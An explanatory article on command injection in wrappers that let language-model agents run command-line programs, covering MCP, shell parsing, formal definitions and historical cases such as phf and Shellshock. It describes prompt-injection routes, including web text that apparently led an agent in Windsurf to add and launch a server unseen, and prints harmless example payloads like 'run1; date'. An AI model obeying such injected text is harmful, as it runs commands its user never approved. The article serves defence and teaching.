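# Command injection in command-line programs wrapped for language-model agents

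## How agents run command-line programs

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions towards a goal that a person has set. The model only produces text, and surrounding software turns some of that text into operations on a computer. Often the operation is to start an older command-line program, which people run by typing its name and some options at a terminal. Because these programs have no windows or buttons, users must put their instructions in the words after the program's name or in files that those words refer to.

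An agent usually runs a command-line program through a wrapper, which is code that presents the program to the agent as a named function with parameters. The wrapper receives a value for each parameter, builds a command from the values and starts the program. If it builds the command carelessly, a value meant as a file name or a label can act as an instruction. The best-known form of this failure is command injection.

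Scientific work depends heavily on programs of this kind. In *Ten recommendations for creating usable bioinformatics command line software*, Seemann (2013) observed that new tools for analysing biological data appeared every day, mostly for the Unix command line, and that in his experience most failed basic usability requirements. Academic groups wrote these tools separately over several decades. Bioconda, a collection of ready-to-install software, held more than 7,000 packages when *BioConvert*, a paper about converting between the many file formats these programs use, was published. Researchers who want to use two tools together often have to convert the first tool's output before the second can read it.

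Short-read aligners, for example, all do the same job. They take the many short DNA fragments, or reads, that a sequencing machine produces and work out where each one belongs on a reference genome. But *Bioboxes*, a proposal for standardised software containers, points out that one aligner may take its input file after `--input`, another after `--fastq`, and a third by the file's position on the command line. The output may be written to different places, and it may or may not be in BAM, the standard format for alignments.

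Rewriting existing scientific code for agents would be an enormous task, and much of it already does what scientists need. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a system that wraps scientific code automatically, identifies the obstacle to using this code as differing interfaces, environments and calling conventions. Wrappers hide those differences. For example, in *BaseCamp* (2026), a set of agents for DNA sequencing, an alignment agent reaches two established programs, BWA and SAMtools, through a tool server, and other agents reach quality-control and variant-calling programs through their own servers.

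An invented aligner, `demoalign`, illustrates the mechanics. It takes a sample label after the option `--label`, then the path of a reference file, then the path of a file of reads. It writes the alignment to standard output, which normally appears on the user's screen.

### Two ways to start a program

On Linux, a program starts through `execve`, a request to the operating system. The caller supplies the path of the program file and an argument vector, the list of separate strings that the new program receives. By convention, the first string is the program's name. The Linux Programmer's Manual, in *execve(2)*, illustrates this with `myecho`, a small program that prints each string it receives on a separate line. Started with its own name, `hello` and `world`, it prints three lines. If the second string were `hello big world`, it would still print three lines, because the list fixes where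 each argument ends. Spaces, quotation marks and semicolons inside a string are ordinary characters. Only the null byte cannot occur inside a string, because it marks the string's end.

The other way is to pass a line of text to a shell. A shell, such as Bash, is a program that interprets the line as code in a small programming language and starts other programs as the code directs. People can type lines into a shell, but another program can also send them directly.

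Many wrappers are written in Python, whose standard library offers both routes through a single function. According to the documentation of the *subprocess* module, passing a list of strings launches the program directly, without a shell unless the caller asks for one. Passing one string with `shell=True` is equivalent to a launch with three strings: `/bin/sh`, `-c` and the whole command line. The operating system receives an argument vector in both cases, but in the second a shell has to parse the third string to determine what to run. According to the documentation, the application that asks for the shell is responsible for quoting.

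A shell may still be involved even when the caller did not request one. On Windows, the underlying system call takes a single string, so Python joins the argument list into one, and Windows may run a batch file in a system shell. The problem is milder on Linux. If the program file is a script whose first line names an interpreter, the operating system starts that interpreter and passes it the original arguments. When the interpreter is a shell, the arguments still arrive as whole strings, but a carelessly written script can split them afterwards.

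### What a shell does with the line

The Open Group (2024) publishes the standard for the shell language, part of a family of Unix standards known as POSIX, and the seven steps in GNU's *Shell Operation*, from the manual for Bash, follow the same order. That order decides which characters can do harm and at what point. Suppose a user types this:

```
demoalign --label $SAMPLE ref.fa "day 3.fq" > aligned.sam
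```

The shell first breaks the line into words and operators. An unquoted space ends a word. Characters such as `>`, `|`, `;` and `&` form operators, which separate commands or connect them to files and to each other. Quotation marks suspend these rules, so `"day 3.fq"` remains one word even though it contains a space. The shell then parses the result into commands, in this case one command with one redirection.

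Quoting means marking a value so that a particular interpreter reads it as one literal piece of text. The Open Group lists fifteen characters, including the space, tab and line break, that users must quote if they want them read literally, and fourteen more that need quoting in some circumstances. Single quotes make every character between them literal, but the quoted text cannot contain a single quote. The dollar sign, backquote and backslash keep their special meanings inside double quotes.

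The shell performs its expansions after it parses the command. Variable expansion replaces `$SAMPLE` with the value stored under that name. Command substitution runs whatever is between `$(` and `)` as a command and puts the output in its place, even inside double quotes, so `"aligned on $(date)"` becomes a phrase with today's date in it. The shell then splits unquoted results into words. If `SAMPLE` holds `liver 7`, the unquoted `$SAMPLE` becomes two words, `liver` and `7`, while `"$SAMPLE"` stays one, as GNU's *Word Splitting* also explains. Next, the shell replaces patterns such as `*.fq` with the names of matching files. Finally, it removes the quotation marks that the user typed.

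The shell then handles redirection by connecting the program's standard output to the file `aligned.sam`. It removes `>` and the file name from the list of words, so `demoalign` never receives them. The shell then starts the program with the remaining words as its argument vector.

A pipe, written `|`, sends the output of one program to the input of another. For example, adding `| gzip` after the reads file in the line above would compress the alignment before it reaches the disk. GNU's *Pipelines* specifies that the shell makes this connection before it applies any redirection in the first command. A single short line can start several programs and pass data among them, which is a good reason for scientists and wrapper authors to use shells.

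The shell finds operators before it expands variables, so it doesn't treat characters in a variable's value as operators. If `SAMPLE` holds `liver > 7`, `demoalign` receives `liver`, `>` and `7` as three of its arguments, and the shell doesn't redirect output to a file named `7`. This protection doesn't apply when other software pastes a value into the command line before the shell reads it. The pasted characters are then part of the program text, and the shell can't distinguish them from what the command's author wrote.

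### From a request to a running process

An agent learns which wrappers exist from tool schemas, which are machine-readable declarations of each wrapper's parameters and the values they may take. Programmers often generate these schemas from the code. In *LARA* (2026), a system for running atomic-scale simulations on supercomputers, a tool developer writes a Python function and marks it for publication, and the function's parameter list and explanatory comment become part of what the model receives. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) takes the same approach with a commercial-style chemical simulator. Its model works from the tool definitions without calling the simulator's own programming interface directly, so a different model can use the same tools.

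Both systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools offered by a server. In MCP, the host is the application the user interacts with. It runs one or more clients, each connected to one server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a code editor whose extension runs three clients, one for a server that handles local files, one for GitHub and one for a database. The guide describes typical servers as thin wrappers around things that already exist.

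For `demoalign`, a server might offer the function `align_reads(reference, reads, label)` and declare it as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "align_reads",
  "description": "Align sequencing reads to a reference genome",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reference": { "type": "string" },
      "reads": { "type": "string" },
      "label": { "type": "string" }
    },
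    "required": ["reference", "reads", "label"]
  }
}
```

Now a user asks the agent to align the reads in `day3.fq` against `ref.fa` and to label the sample "liver 7". Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request passes through these steps:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message, usually before the user has asked for anything, and the server returns its declarations. The host places them in the text that the model receives.
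2. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions, selects `align_reads` and writes a value for each parameter.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` message that contains the tool's name and the three values, each as a separate string in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
4. The server passes the values to the wrapper.
5. The wrapper builds a command and starts `demoalign`, either directly or through a shell.
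6. The server returns the program's output, or an error message, and the client gives it to the model, which may answer the user or make another call.

Through the fourth step, JSON keeps `liver 7` separate from `ref.fa`, whatever characters either contains. The fifth step can lose that separation, and MCP doesn't cover that step because the protocol governs messages and leaves the inside of the wrapper to its author. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VIPER-MCP*, a study of security flaws in tool servers, that many servers have direct access to local files, processes and networks, while the agent is responsible by default for constructing safe arguments.

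The specification requires servers to "validate all tool inputs", but it does not define a valid sample label. A parameter declared only as a string, as all three are here, accepts any text. The declarations are written in JSON Schema, which can express tighter rules, such as a list of permitted values or a pattern that the text must match. Since a July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) has allowed tool authors to use every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call and that the host show the user the values before sending them. How much this helps depends on whether the person can tell when something is wrong with a file path.

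A model may copy values from sources other than the user, such as a label in a spreadsheet or a file name in the output of an earlier tool. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads, such as a paragraph on a web page or a note in a data file, that steers the agent as if it were an instruction. The person who writes this text does not need access to the tool server, because the agent picks the tool and passes the value on. Sun and colleagues assume this situation in their threat model.

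### One wrapper, written twice

The shorter way to write the body of `align_reads` is to paste the values into a line and give the line to a shell:

```python
def align_reads(reference, reads, label):
    command = f"demoalign --label {label} {reference} {reads} > aligned.sam"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The `f` in front of the text makes Python replace each name in braces with its value. A researcher who has run `demoalign` by hand for years will recognise the line at once, and it works for a label such as `liver7`. The other version builds an argument vector:

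```python
def align_reads(reference, reads, label):
    with open("aligned.sam", "wb") as output:
        subprocess.run(["demoalign", "--label", label, reference, reads],
                       stdout=output)
```

There is no shell here to act on `>`, so the wrapper opens the output file itself and connects it to the program. A pipe would take more work still: the wrapper would have to start two processes and join them. For the label `liver 7`, the strings that reach `demoalign` differ:

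| Position | Pasted string | Argument vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `demoalign` | `demoalign` |
| 1 | `--label` | `--label` |
| 2 | `liver` | `liver 7` |
| 3 | `7` | `ref.fa` |
| 4 | `ref.fa` | `day3.fq` |
| 5 | `day3.fq` | |

In the pasted version, the sample gets the label `liver`, and `demoalign` looks for a reference genome in a file named `7`. A space in the user's label is enough to cause this error, without any attack. Putting single quotes around `{label}` in the template would fix this case, but the apostrophe in a label like `patient's liver` would close the quotation early, and the shell would stop with a syntax error. Python's `shlex.quote` function handles such values correctly for Unix shells, but the author must remember to apply it to every value in every command. A single unquoted value can break the command, and if it contains a character that separates commands, the shell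 will run whatever follows that character.

The vector version needs no quoting because no shell parses the label. It determines where each string begins and ends, but `demoalign` still interprets every string by its own rules.

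## What counts as command injection

Command injection occurs when a supplied value changes the structure of the command that a shell runs. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CWE-78. This definition is hard to apply without an exact meaning for "structure". For example, in the pasted version of `align_reads`, the space in the label `liver 7` misdirected `demoalign`. There was no attacker, and the shell started only the intended program, so it isn't obvious whether this was an injection.

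Buro and Mastroeni observe in *Abstract Code Injection* that several approaches aim to prevent code injection, but only a few address the harder problem of defining it. Two of these definitions are useful for wrappers. Both were developed for database queries but were intended to cover shell commands as well.

### The parse-tree definition

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) studies web applications that build SQL database queries by joining fixed text to text from users. The application handles a query as a string, but the database parses it as a structured command. The pasted `align_reads` has the same problem with a shell.

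A parse tree shows how an interpreter groups a command's characters into words, and the words into larger units, according to the rules of a grammar. Each unit is a node. The leaves at the bottom are pieces of the command's text, and the root at the top covers the whole command.

In the formal definition, an application *P* takes inputs *i₁* to *iₙ*, may change each one with a filter *f*, and joins the results to constant strings to produce a query *q*. The application's author also chooses a set *U* of grammar symbols, which are the kinds of node that an input may fill. The query is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

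- *q* has a valid parse tree.
- At least one filtered input *fₖ(iₖ)* appears in *q* without being a valid syntactic form there. That is, no node of a kind in *U* has exactly this input as its leaves, with nothing missing and nothing extra.

The first condition excludes text that the interpreter would reject, so the syntax error from the label `patient's liver` was not an injection. The second condition applies to the value after filtering, because that is the text that enters the command.

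For `align_reads`, a sensible *U* contains one kind of node, the word. With the label `run1`, the shell's parse tree looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
command line
└─ simple command
   ├─ program name: demoalign
   ├─ word: --label
   ├─ word: run1              (the label)
   ├─ word: ref.fa
   ├─ word: day3.fq
   └─ redirection: > aligned.sam
```

The label fills one word node completely. With the label `run1; date`, the tree becomes:

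```
command line
├─ simple command
│  ├─ program name: demoalign
│  ├─ word: --label
│  └─ word: run1              (the label starts here)
├─ separator: ;               (still the label)
└─ simple command
   ├─ program name: date      (the label ends here)
   ├─ word: ref.fa
   ├─ word: day3.fq
   └─ redirection: > aligned.sam
```

There are now two commands, and the label covers the end of the first, the separator and the beginning of the second. Only the root node contains all three pieces, and it also contains text from the template. No word node matches the label, so this is an injection.

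The template's remaining words have also moved to a different command. `demoalign` starts without a reference or any reads, and `date`, a harmless program that prints the current date and time, receives two file names that it can't use. `date` stops with an error, and the shell leaves `aligned.sam` empty. The injection achieves nothing here, but it still counts because the definition depends only on the change of structure.

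By the same test, the label `liver 7` counts as an "attack", even though a researcher typed it in good faith, because it fills two neighbouring word nodes and no single node covers just those two. The name is unfortunate, but the result is useful to a wrapper's author because code that mishandles a space will also mishandle a semicolon. If the wrapper applies `shlex.quote`, the filtered value, including its quotation marks, is the single word `'run1; date'`. If the wrapper passes an argument vector, there is no shell command for the label to alter.

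Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a checker called SQLCHECK. It puts markers around every input before the application builds a query, then parses the query with a modified grammar in which the markers may surround only permitted nodes. If the parse fails, SQLCHECK blocks the query. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from an independent group's collection of known exploits, and Su and Wassermann acknowledge that nobody had written them to defeat SQLCHECK. The test is therefore good evidence that the software implements the definition correctly, but weaker evidence that the definition covers everything it should.

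### A rival definition

Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, argue that a change of structure is the wrong test. They divide the symbols of a command into code and noncode. A symbol is noncode if it belongs to a closed value, which is a fully evaluated part of the command with no variables, such as a number or a quoted string; all other symbols are code. An attack occurs when the application has copied at least one of the command's code symbols from an untrusted input. Applying this definition requires a record of which symbols came from untrusted inputs. The usual technique is taint tracking, which marks those symbols on arrival and copies the marks whenever the application copies the symbols.

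Ray and Ligatti compare the two definitions on eleven short queries, and the definitions agree on only three. In one disputed query, the input is a call to a function named `exit` where the application expected a number. The call fills a whole expression node, so it can pass the parse-tree test even though the database will run the function. Another query puts a dot between a user-supplied file name and a user-supplied extension to make one quoted string. Neither input fills a whole node, so the query is an attack under the parse-tree definition, even though the user has supplied only data.

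Both kinds of disagreement occur in shell commands. A command substitution such as `$(date)` is a single word in the shell's grammar, but the shell runs `date` to get the word's value. Conversely, a wrapper may build one label from two parameters, as in `--label {sample}_{run}`, so that neither value is a whole word. The table shows how the definitions classify some labels if a whole word is the only permitted node.

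| Value from the caller | Text in the command | Injection under Su and Wassermann? | Injection under Ray and Ligatti? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run1` | `--label run1` | No | No |
| `run1; date` | `--label run1; date` | Yes | Yes |
| `liver 7` | `--label liver 7` | Yes | Yes |
| `$(date)` | `--label $(date)` | No | Yes |
| `liver` and `7` | `--label liver_7` | Yes | No |

Ray and Ligatti's definition gives the better results in the last two rows, since a wrapper's author would want to stop `$(date)` and has no reason to stop `liver_7`. But the result for `$(date)` depends on the choice of *U*. With a finer grammar that separates plain words from words containing substitutions, an author could permit only the plain ones. Ray and Ligatti reply that an engineer may not know which nodes to permit, and may want to permit the same kind in one place and forbid it in another. Su and Wassermann had partly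 anticipated this objection, because their method allows a separate policy for each combination of input and query. Ray and Ligatti's method requires a complete account of the closed values in the language, and they concede that the older definitions may be preferable where this is difficult to produce.

Another result in their paper matters more to wrapper authors than the choice between definitions. For a simplified version of SQL, Ray and Ligatti prove that if an application always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its queries, and at least one non-empty value of that input gives a valid query, then some other value will inject code. The proof constructs that value for each place where the input could appear. They describe the technique as general, and the pasted `align_reads` is an application of this type. An author who pastes unchecked values can't make the template safe by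 arranging its fixed text more carefully.

### Neighbouring failures

"Code injection" has several meanings. Ray and Ligatti use it for the failure that Su and Wassermann call command injection. *WarGames in memory* (2013), an overview of attacks on running programs, separates the two and uses "code injection" for attacks that place new executable code in a program's memory. For wrappers, the most useful meaning is that a value becomes source code in the wrapper's own language, as when a Python wrapper passes a label to `eval`, a function that runs text as Python. This can happen without a shell, and quoting the label for a shell wouldn't prevent it.

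Prompt injection affects an earlier step, when the model decides which tool to call and what values to pass. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists failure to validate input and failure to keep it apart from instructions as separate threats. Either kind of injection can occur alone. A note in a data file that persuades an agent to align the wrong patient's reads is a prompt injection, but the command's structure stays intact if every value is an ordinary file name. If a user types `run1; date` as a label, that is a command injection even though nobody has misled the model. The two can combine when text on a web page leads the agent to supply that label itself.

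Aligning the wrong patient's reads is also a misuse of a permitted command. Each value fills its own node and contains no code, so neither definition covers this misuse, however serious the result. A parser can't detect that a user has no right to a file, so preventing this failure depends on permissions. Su and Wassermann likewise exclude harm caused by the fixed part of a command. If a programmer writes a query that deletes a needed table, the application has a bug, but no injection has occurred.

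Argument injection (CWE-88) also leaves the shell's parse tree unchanged. A label that begins with a hyphen is still one word to the shell, but `demoalign` may read it as an option. Some programs also contain interpreters that can run commands from a parameter or an input file after the shell has parsed the command line.

### A tool for running any command

Many agents have a general tool, such as `run_command(command)`, that passes its whole value to a shell. The template contains no fixed text, so the value fills the root of the tree. Under the parse-tree definition, the tool's author has to include the root in *U*, and then no valid command can be an injection. Su and Wassermann allow for applications like this. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users store parts of queries for later use, and a checker that accepted only literal values would break that feature. They also warn that a malicious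 user could save a destructive query under an innocent title and wait for someone else to run it.

Ray and Ligatti classify the case the opposite way. Their example is phpMyAdmin, a web page where people type database commands. Under their definition, everything a user types there is code injection if the user counts as untrusted, even though the programmers expected it and it need not be a problem. They accept this result because they consider a programmer's intentions too subjective for a definition. They compare injection to a memory error, which is still technically an error even if a programmer caused it deliberately to make a program faster.

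Ray and Ligatti's definition is harder to apply to language models because it depends on tracing symbols from an untrusted source. After reading a hostile web page, a model may write a command in its own words. If only directly copied symbols count as tainted, that command may contain none. Ray and Ligatti also describe a broader rule, under which everything computed from an untrusted input is tainted. A model's output can depend on all the text it has read, so under this rule almost every command would be tainted. Neither rule separates harmful commands from useful ones. For a tool like `run_command`, it is more productive to ask who can call it and what the resulting process can reach.

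### A value quoted for the wrong interpreter

Quoting protects a value only from the interpreter whose rules the quoting follows. In one of Su and Wassermann's examples, an online shop doubles every single quotation mark in its inputs, which is the correct way to write one inside an SQL string. But the query template puts no quotation marks around one of the inputs, a number. An attacker can use that input to add a condition to the query without typing a quotation mark, and the shop then returns every stored card number.

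A similar mistake is easy to make in a wrapper for an agent, because the values arrive as JSON. A developer might convert a label back into a JSON string and paste the result into a shell command. The shell reads the label `run1; date` as one word because it is now in double quotation marks, so a quick test with that label passes. But if the label is `$(date)`, the shell still runs `date`, because double quotation marks don't prevent command substitution. Single quotation marks would prevent it in Bash, but they have no special meaning in `cmd.exe`, the traditional Windows shell.

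Another case arises when a client uses a shell command to open a web address supplied by a server. Valid web addresses often contain `&`, but a shell treats it as the end of a command, so Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids clients to open addresses through a shell. In all these cases, the program pasted a value that was valid in one language into another. Both formal definitions handle this correctly as long as the tester uses the grammar of the interpreter that finally receives the text.

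### A field that holds a command

MCP clients often start a server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through its standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. The client reads a program name and a list of arguments from a configuration entry and launches that program. Cantina, a security company, quotes the description of the `command` field in MCP's official Python library: "The executable to run to start the server." A typical entry has `python` in that field and `myapp.py` in the argument list.

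In April 2026 the security company OX Security published a report that called this launch mechanism a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes the problem to a design decision by Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, not to a coding error. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed it in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter the launch details of their own MCP servers. The application ran any program a user named. If the program wasn't an MCP server, the user got an error message, but only after the program had run. OX then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's libraries and used it to run commands on six live services.

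Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the design. According to ITPro, Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it required "explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX objected that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not be expected to discover the problem themselves.

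The library receives the program's name in a field meant for program names, so the value stays in its intended place. Under the parse-tree definition, this is not injection if *U* includes program names. Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, the name of a function to run is code, and the name of a program to run is code for the same reason, so taking it from an untrusted source is injection. The CWE-78 entry also covers software that lets an outside input select the program to run. The classification therefore depends on who fills in the field. A developer who writes `python` there is using the library as intended. If a web service copies the value from a stranger's form, that is a serious flaw in the service.

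Anthropic has the better case on the first question, whether the library itself contains a command injection. A function for launching programs has to launch the program it receives, as Python's `subprocess` module does. Model Context Protocol's security policy states that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once the client has started it. But Anthropic's argument about user permission applies only to someone who changes the configuration on their own computer. On a public web service, the person who enters the command usually doesn't own the machine that runs it. Even on a personal computer, the user may not have given permission. OX reports that in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, text from a web page led the agent to add a server to the configuration file, and the editor launched the server without showing the user the change.

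The MCP project had recognised part of this risk before OX's report. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule, since adopted, for clients that install local servers with one click. These clients must show the user the exact command, with all its arguments, and wait for approval. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command. The rule also does not cover web services that accept server settings through a form.

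The second question is whether the library should make this mistake harder to make. OX proposed that developers either specify the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or set an option named `allow_unsafe_command_execution` before the library will accept any other command. The option wouldn't stop a careless developer, but a colleague reviewing the code would see it. A list of permitted program names gives limited protection because many programs can start others. OX got past such a list in Flowise, a tool for building agents, by giving a permitted program an argument that made it run a different command. A list that also fixed the arguments would have prevented this, but users couldn't then add a server that the developer hadn't foreseen.

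## Why character filters failed in legacy scripts

The problem with the pasted `align_reads` appeared in web programming about thirty years before it appeared in agent tools. In the 1990s, web servers answered many requests by starting a script under a convention called the Common Gateway Interface (CGI). The server gave the script whatever a visitor had typed into a form and sent the script's output back to the browser. Many of these scripts were wrappers that pasted the form fields into a command line for an existing Unix program and handed the line to a shell.

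Programmers knew that a semicolon in a form field could start a second command, so they usually sanitised a value before using it, meaning they changed or removed certain characters. They worked from a denylist, a list of forbidden characters, and allowed all others.

### The missing newline

One such script, phf, searched a phone directory by running a program named `ph`. It came as sample code with two web servers of the time, NCSA's and Apache. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of software flaws, reproduces the relevant lines in its note *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001). The script began a string with `ph` and a fixed option, added text from the form in up to three places, and passed the result to `popen`, a C function that runs a string as a shell command and returns the output.

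Before adding each piece, phf called a function named `escape_shell_cmd`, which put a backslash in front of every character on a denylist. A backslash normally makes a shell read the next character literally. In Python, the function would look like this:

```python
SPECIAL = "&;`'\"|*?~<>^()[]{}$\\"

def escape_shell_cmd(value):
    return "".join("\\" + c if c in SPECIAL else c for c in value)
```

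If `align_reads` used this function, the label `run1; date` would become `run1\; date`, and `demoalign` would receive `run1;` and `date` as two arguments. The space would still cause trouble, but the shell wouldn't run `date`. Now suppose the label has a line break where the semicolon was. The function leaves it alone, and the shell receives two lines:

```
demoalign --label run1
date ref.fa day3.fq > aligned.sam
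```

A shell treats a newline as the end of a command, so it runs `demoalign` and then `date` when a newline separates them. The filter in phf also failed to catch newlines, which let any visitor run programs with the web server's permissions.

On 5 February 1996, Jennifer Myers pointed out on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that a published set of CGI guidelines omitted the newline from its list of characters to remove from form fields. The list in `escape_shell_cmd` omits it too. Each list contains twenty characters, sixteen of which appear in both. Myers suggested adding the newline. Andersen (1996) replied the same day that this would close the hole but perpetuate a mistake in the way CGI scripts handled input.

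In March, CERT/CC (1996) reprinted an Australian advisory on phf as CA-1996-06 and warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw. NCSA's patch added one character to the filter's list. The advisory offered the patch to sites that still wanted to use the function, but described avoiding shell-based library calls altogether as more secure. An update reported that the web server's own source contained an identical copy of the function. Cleanup was slow, partly because many people didn't realise they were running phf, as Gottfrid (1996) wrote on another mailing list that September. Attackers exploited phf widely into 1997.

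Even the patched function handled the newline differently from the other twenty characters. When a shell finds a backslash at the end of a line, it deletes both the backslash and the line break. The patch therefore stopped the second command, but only by silently turning a label of `run1` and `date` on separate lines into `run1date`.

### Listing what is permitted

In November 1997 CERT/CC urged sites to review all their CGI scripts regularly because many authors had not sanitised user input well enough. It attached a technical note recommending an allowlist, which forbids every character not explicitly permitted. In a later note on phf, CERT/CC again advised "permitting only those characters that you are certain you can handle correctly."

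An allowlist is safer than a denylist when its author forgets a character. The omission blocks a harmless value, and a user soon complains, whereas a gap in a denylist lets a harmful value through, and people may not notice until an attacker uses it. CERT/CC's sample program permitted letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, full stops and at signs and replaced everything else with an underscore, so it would have caught a newline even if its author had never thought of one.

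The sample still had a mistake, which Bacon (1997) pointed out on 11 November: it also let square brackets through. The author had put brackets around the list, as Perl's search patterns require, but then used it in an operator that treats brackets as ordinary characters. AUSCERT, the Australian response team, redistributed a version of the note dated 12 November. A shell uses square brackets in file-name patterns, so the mistake could have changed which files a command read, but brackets alone couldn't start a second command.

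A newline can also get past an allowlist. In Python, `re.match` with the pattern `^[A-Za-z0-9_]+$`, meant to permit only letters, digits and underscores, accepts `run1` followed by a newline because `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a value. `re.fullmatch` rejects the same input.

CERT/CC's sample sanitised its input, which makes the input safer for the shell but can corrupt the data. Galaxy, a web platform for scientific programs, also replaces characters that are not on its allowed list by default. Changing the label `liver 7` to `liver_7` does little harm, but changing the file name `day 3.fq` to `day_3.fq` may select another sample's reads. In SMILES, a text notation chemists often use for molecules, `CC(C)C` is isobutane. A filter that deletes parentheses turns it into `CCCC`, which is butane, and the calculation runs on the wrong molecule without an error. Validation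 instead applies a stated rule to accept or reject a value without changing it, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

### Perl's taint mode

Both kinds of list also fail when the programmer forgets to apply them. In phf's source, a comment next to the call that filters the server name reads "oops" and is dated 22 February 1994, presumably because someone had first left the call out.

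Perl, the language of many CGI scripts, offered a remedy called taint mode, a built-in form of the taint tracking that Ray and Ligatti's definition relies on. The interpreter marks form fields, environment variables, the contents of files and other data from outside the program, along with any value computed from them. If the program passes a marked value to `system`, the function that runs commands, Perl stops with a fatal error, as SEI, the software engineering institute that houses CERT/CC, explains. According to Perl's security manual, the checks start automatically when a program runs with different permissions from those of the user who started it. Otherwise, the author can turn them on with the option `-T`:

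```perl
#!/usr/bin/perl -T
$ENV{PATH} = "/usr/bin";
delete @ENV{qw(IFS CDPATH ENV BASH_ENV)};
my $label = $ENV{QUERY_STRING};
my ($checked) = $label =~ /^([A-Za-z0-9_]+)\z/ or die "invalid label";
system("demoalign --label $checked ref.fa day3.fq > aligned.sam");
```

Perl marks `$label` as tainted because it comes from the web request. The next line matches it against a pattern and keeps the text that the parentheses capture, which Perl treats as clean. Perl would have refused to run the command if the script had inserted `$label` directly.

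Perl removes the mark even if the pattern accepts any text, so taint mode ensures that the author wrote a check, but not that the check is adequate. Taint mode also follows data only through computation. Ubuntu's *perlsec*, a more recent copy of the manual, gives the example of a program that uses a marked value to choose between two fixed strings. The result is unmarked, which is sensible because the programmer wrote both strings. A wrapper that offers a choice between `fast` and `accurate` could work the same way. Python has no built-in equivalent, so finding an unchecked value in a Python wrapper takes code review or separate analysis tools.

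The script's second and third lines deal with environment variables, named pieces of text that a process inherits from the one that started it. Some of them change how a shell behaves, so taint mode also stops the script from starting a program while any of a few specific variables contains outside data. In 2014 this list was also found to be incomplete.

### Shellshock

In September 2014 Stéphane Chazelas reported a flaw in Bash that soon became known as Shellshock. Bash lets users define functions, which are named groups of commands, and pass them on to other copies of Bash. It did this by storing the text of the function in an environment variable. On a web server, that feature could run a stranger's code in the following way:

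1. A browser sent a request with headers, short lines of information such as the browser's name and version.
2. The web server copied the headers into environment variables, as CGI requires, and started a script.
3. The script ran a command through a shell, which on many systems was Bash.
4. Before reading the command, Bash looked through the variables it had inherited. If a value began like a function definition, Bash passed the value to its own parser in order to recreate the function.
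5. The parser didn't stop at the end of the function. It also ran any commands that came after it.

No filter on the command would have helped, because the harmful text was never in the command. The script might have run only `date`, with no form field in the command and nothing to quote. Su and Wassermann define injection by the inputs that appear inside the finished query, so by their definition the command contained no injection. Taint mode would also have found no outside data in the command, and it did not check the variables that carried the headers.

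Whether a script was exposed could depend on the machine. Debian and Ubuntu use dash, a smaller shell without this feature, for `/bin/sh`. A script that launched its program directly was safe only if that program didn't start Bash itself. The first Bash patch was incomplete, and researchers found further problems within days. Bash's developers then restricted the feature to variables with specially formed names, which a web request cannot create.

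The Shellshock flaw had been in Bash since 1989, but until it became public, server operators had no reason to filter the header that names the browser. Afterwards, they could block headers that looked like function definitions, which stopped many simple attacks. A more general precaution, which wrapper authors can still use, is to give each program only the environment variables it needs. Python's `subprocess` functions accept these variables through the `env` parameter, but pass on all variables by default.

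### Why denylists stay incomplete

To write a complete denylist, a programmer has to predict how a shell will interpret every possible value, which requires knowing the shell's full grammar. phf's list contained all twelve visible characters among the fifteen that POSIX always requires users to quote. It lacked the space, the tab and the newline, which are easy to overlook because they are invisible.

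The programmer must also know which shell will run the command, and which version of it. MITRE's catalogue entry for this mistake, *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* (CWE-184, 2006), warns that a list may omit a character that is special in only one shell. The percent sign, for example, is ordinary text in most positions in Bash but marks variables in the Windows shell `cmd.exe`. A script's author may not know where people will install it, and a later version of a shell may add new syntax.

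Finally, the effect of a character depends on its position in the command. Here are the rules for Bash:

| Text in the value | Outside quotation marks | Inside double quotation marks | Inside single quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` or a line break | Ends the command | Literal | Literal |
| `$(` | Starts a command substitution | Starts a command substitution | Literal |
| `'` | Starts a quotation | Literal | Ends the quotation |
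| `\;` | Literal semicolon | Backslash and semicolon, both literal | Backslash and semicolon, both literal |

Putting single quotation marks around the label in the template while keeping `escape_shell_cmd` can fail even on an ordinary label. The function turns `patient's liver` into `patient\'s liver`, but a backslash has no effect inside single quotation marks, so the apostrophe causes the same syntax error as it would without the filter. The two precautions conflict because the filter is meant for unquoted values.

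Python's `shlex.quote` avoids most of these difficulties. It leaves a value unchanged only if every character is on a short allowlist. It puts any other value in single quotation marks, so it has to escape only one character, the single quotation mark, instead of twenty or thirty. But the result is still wrong if the template puts the value inside another pair of quotation marks.

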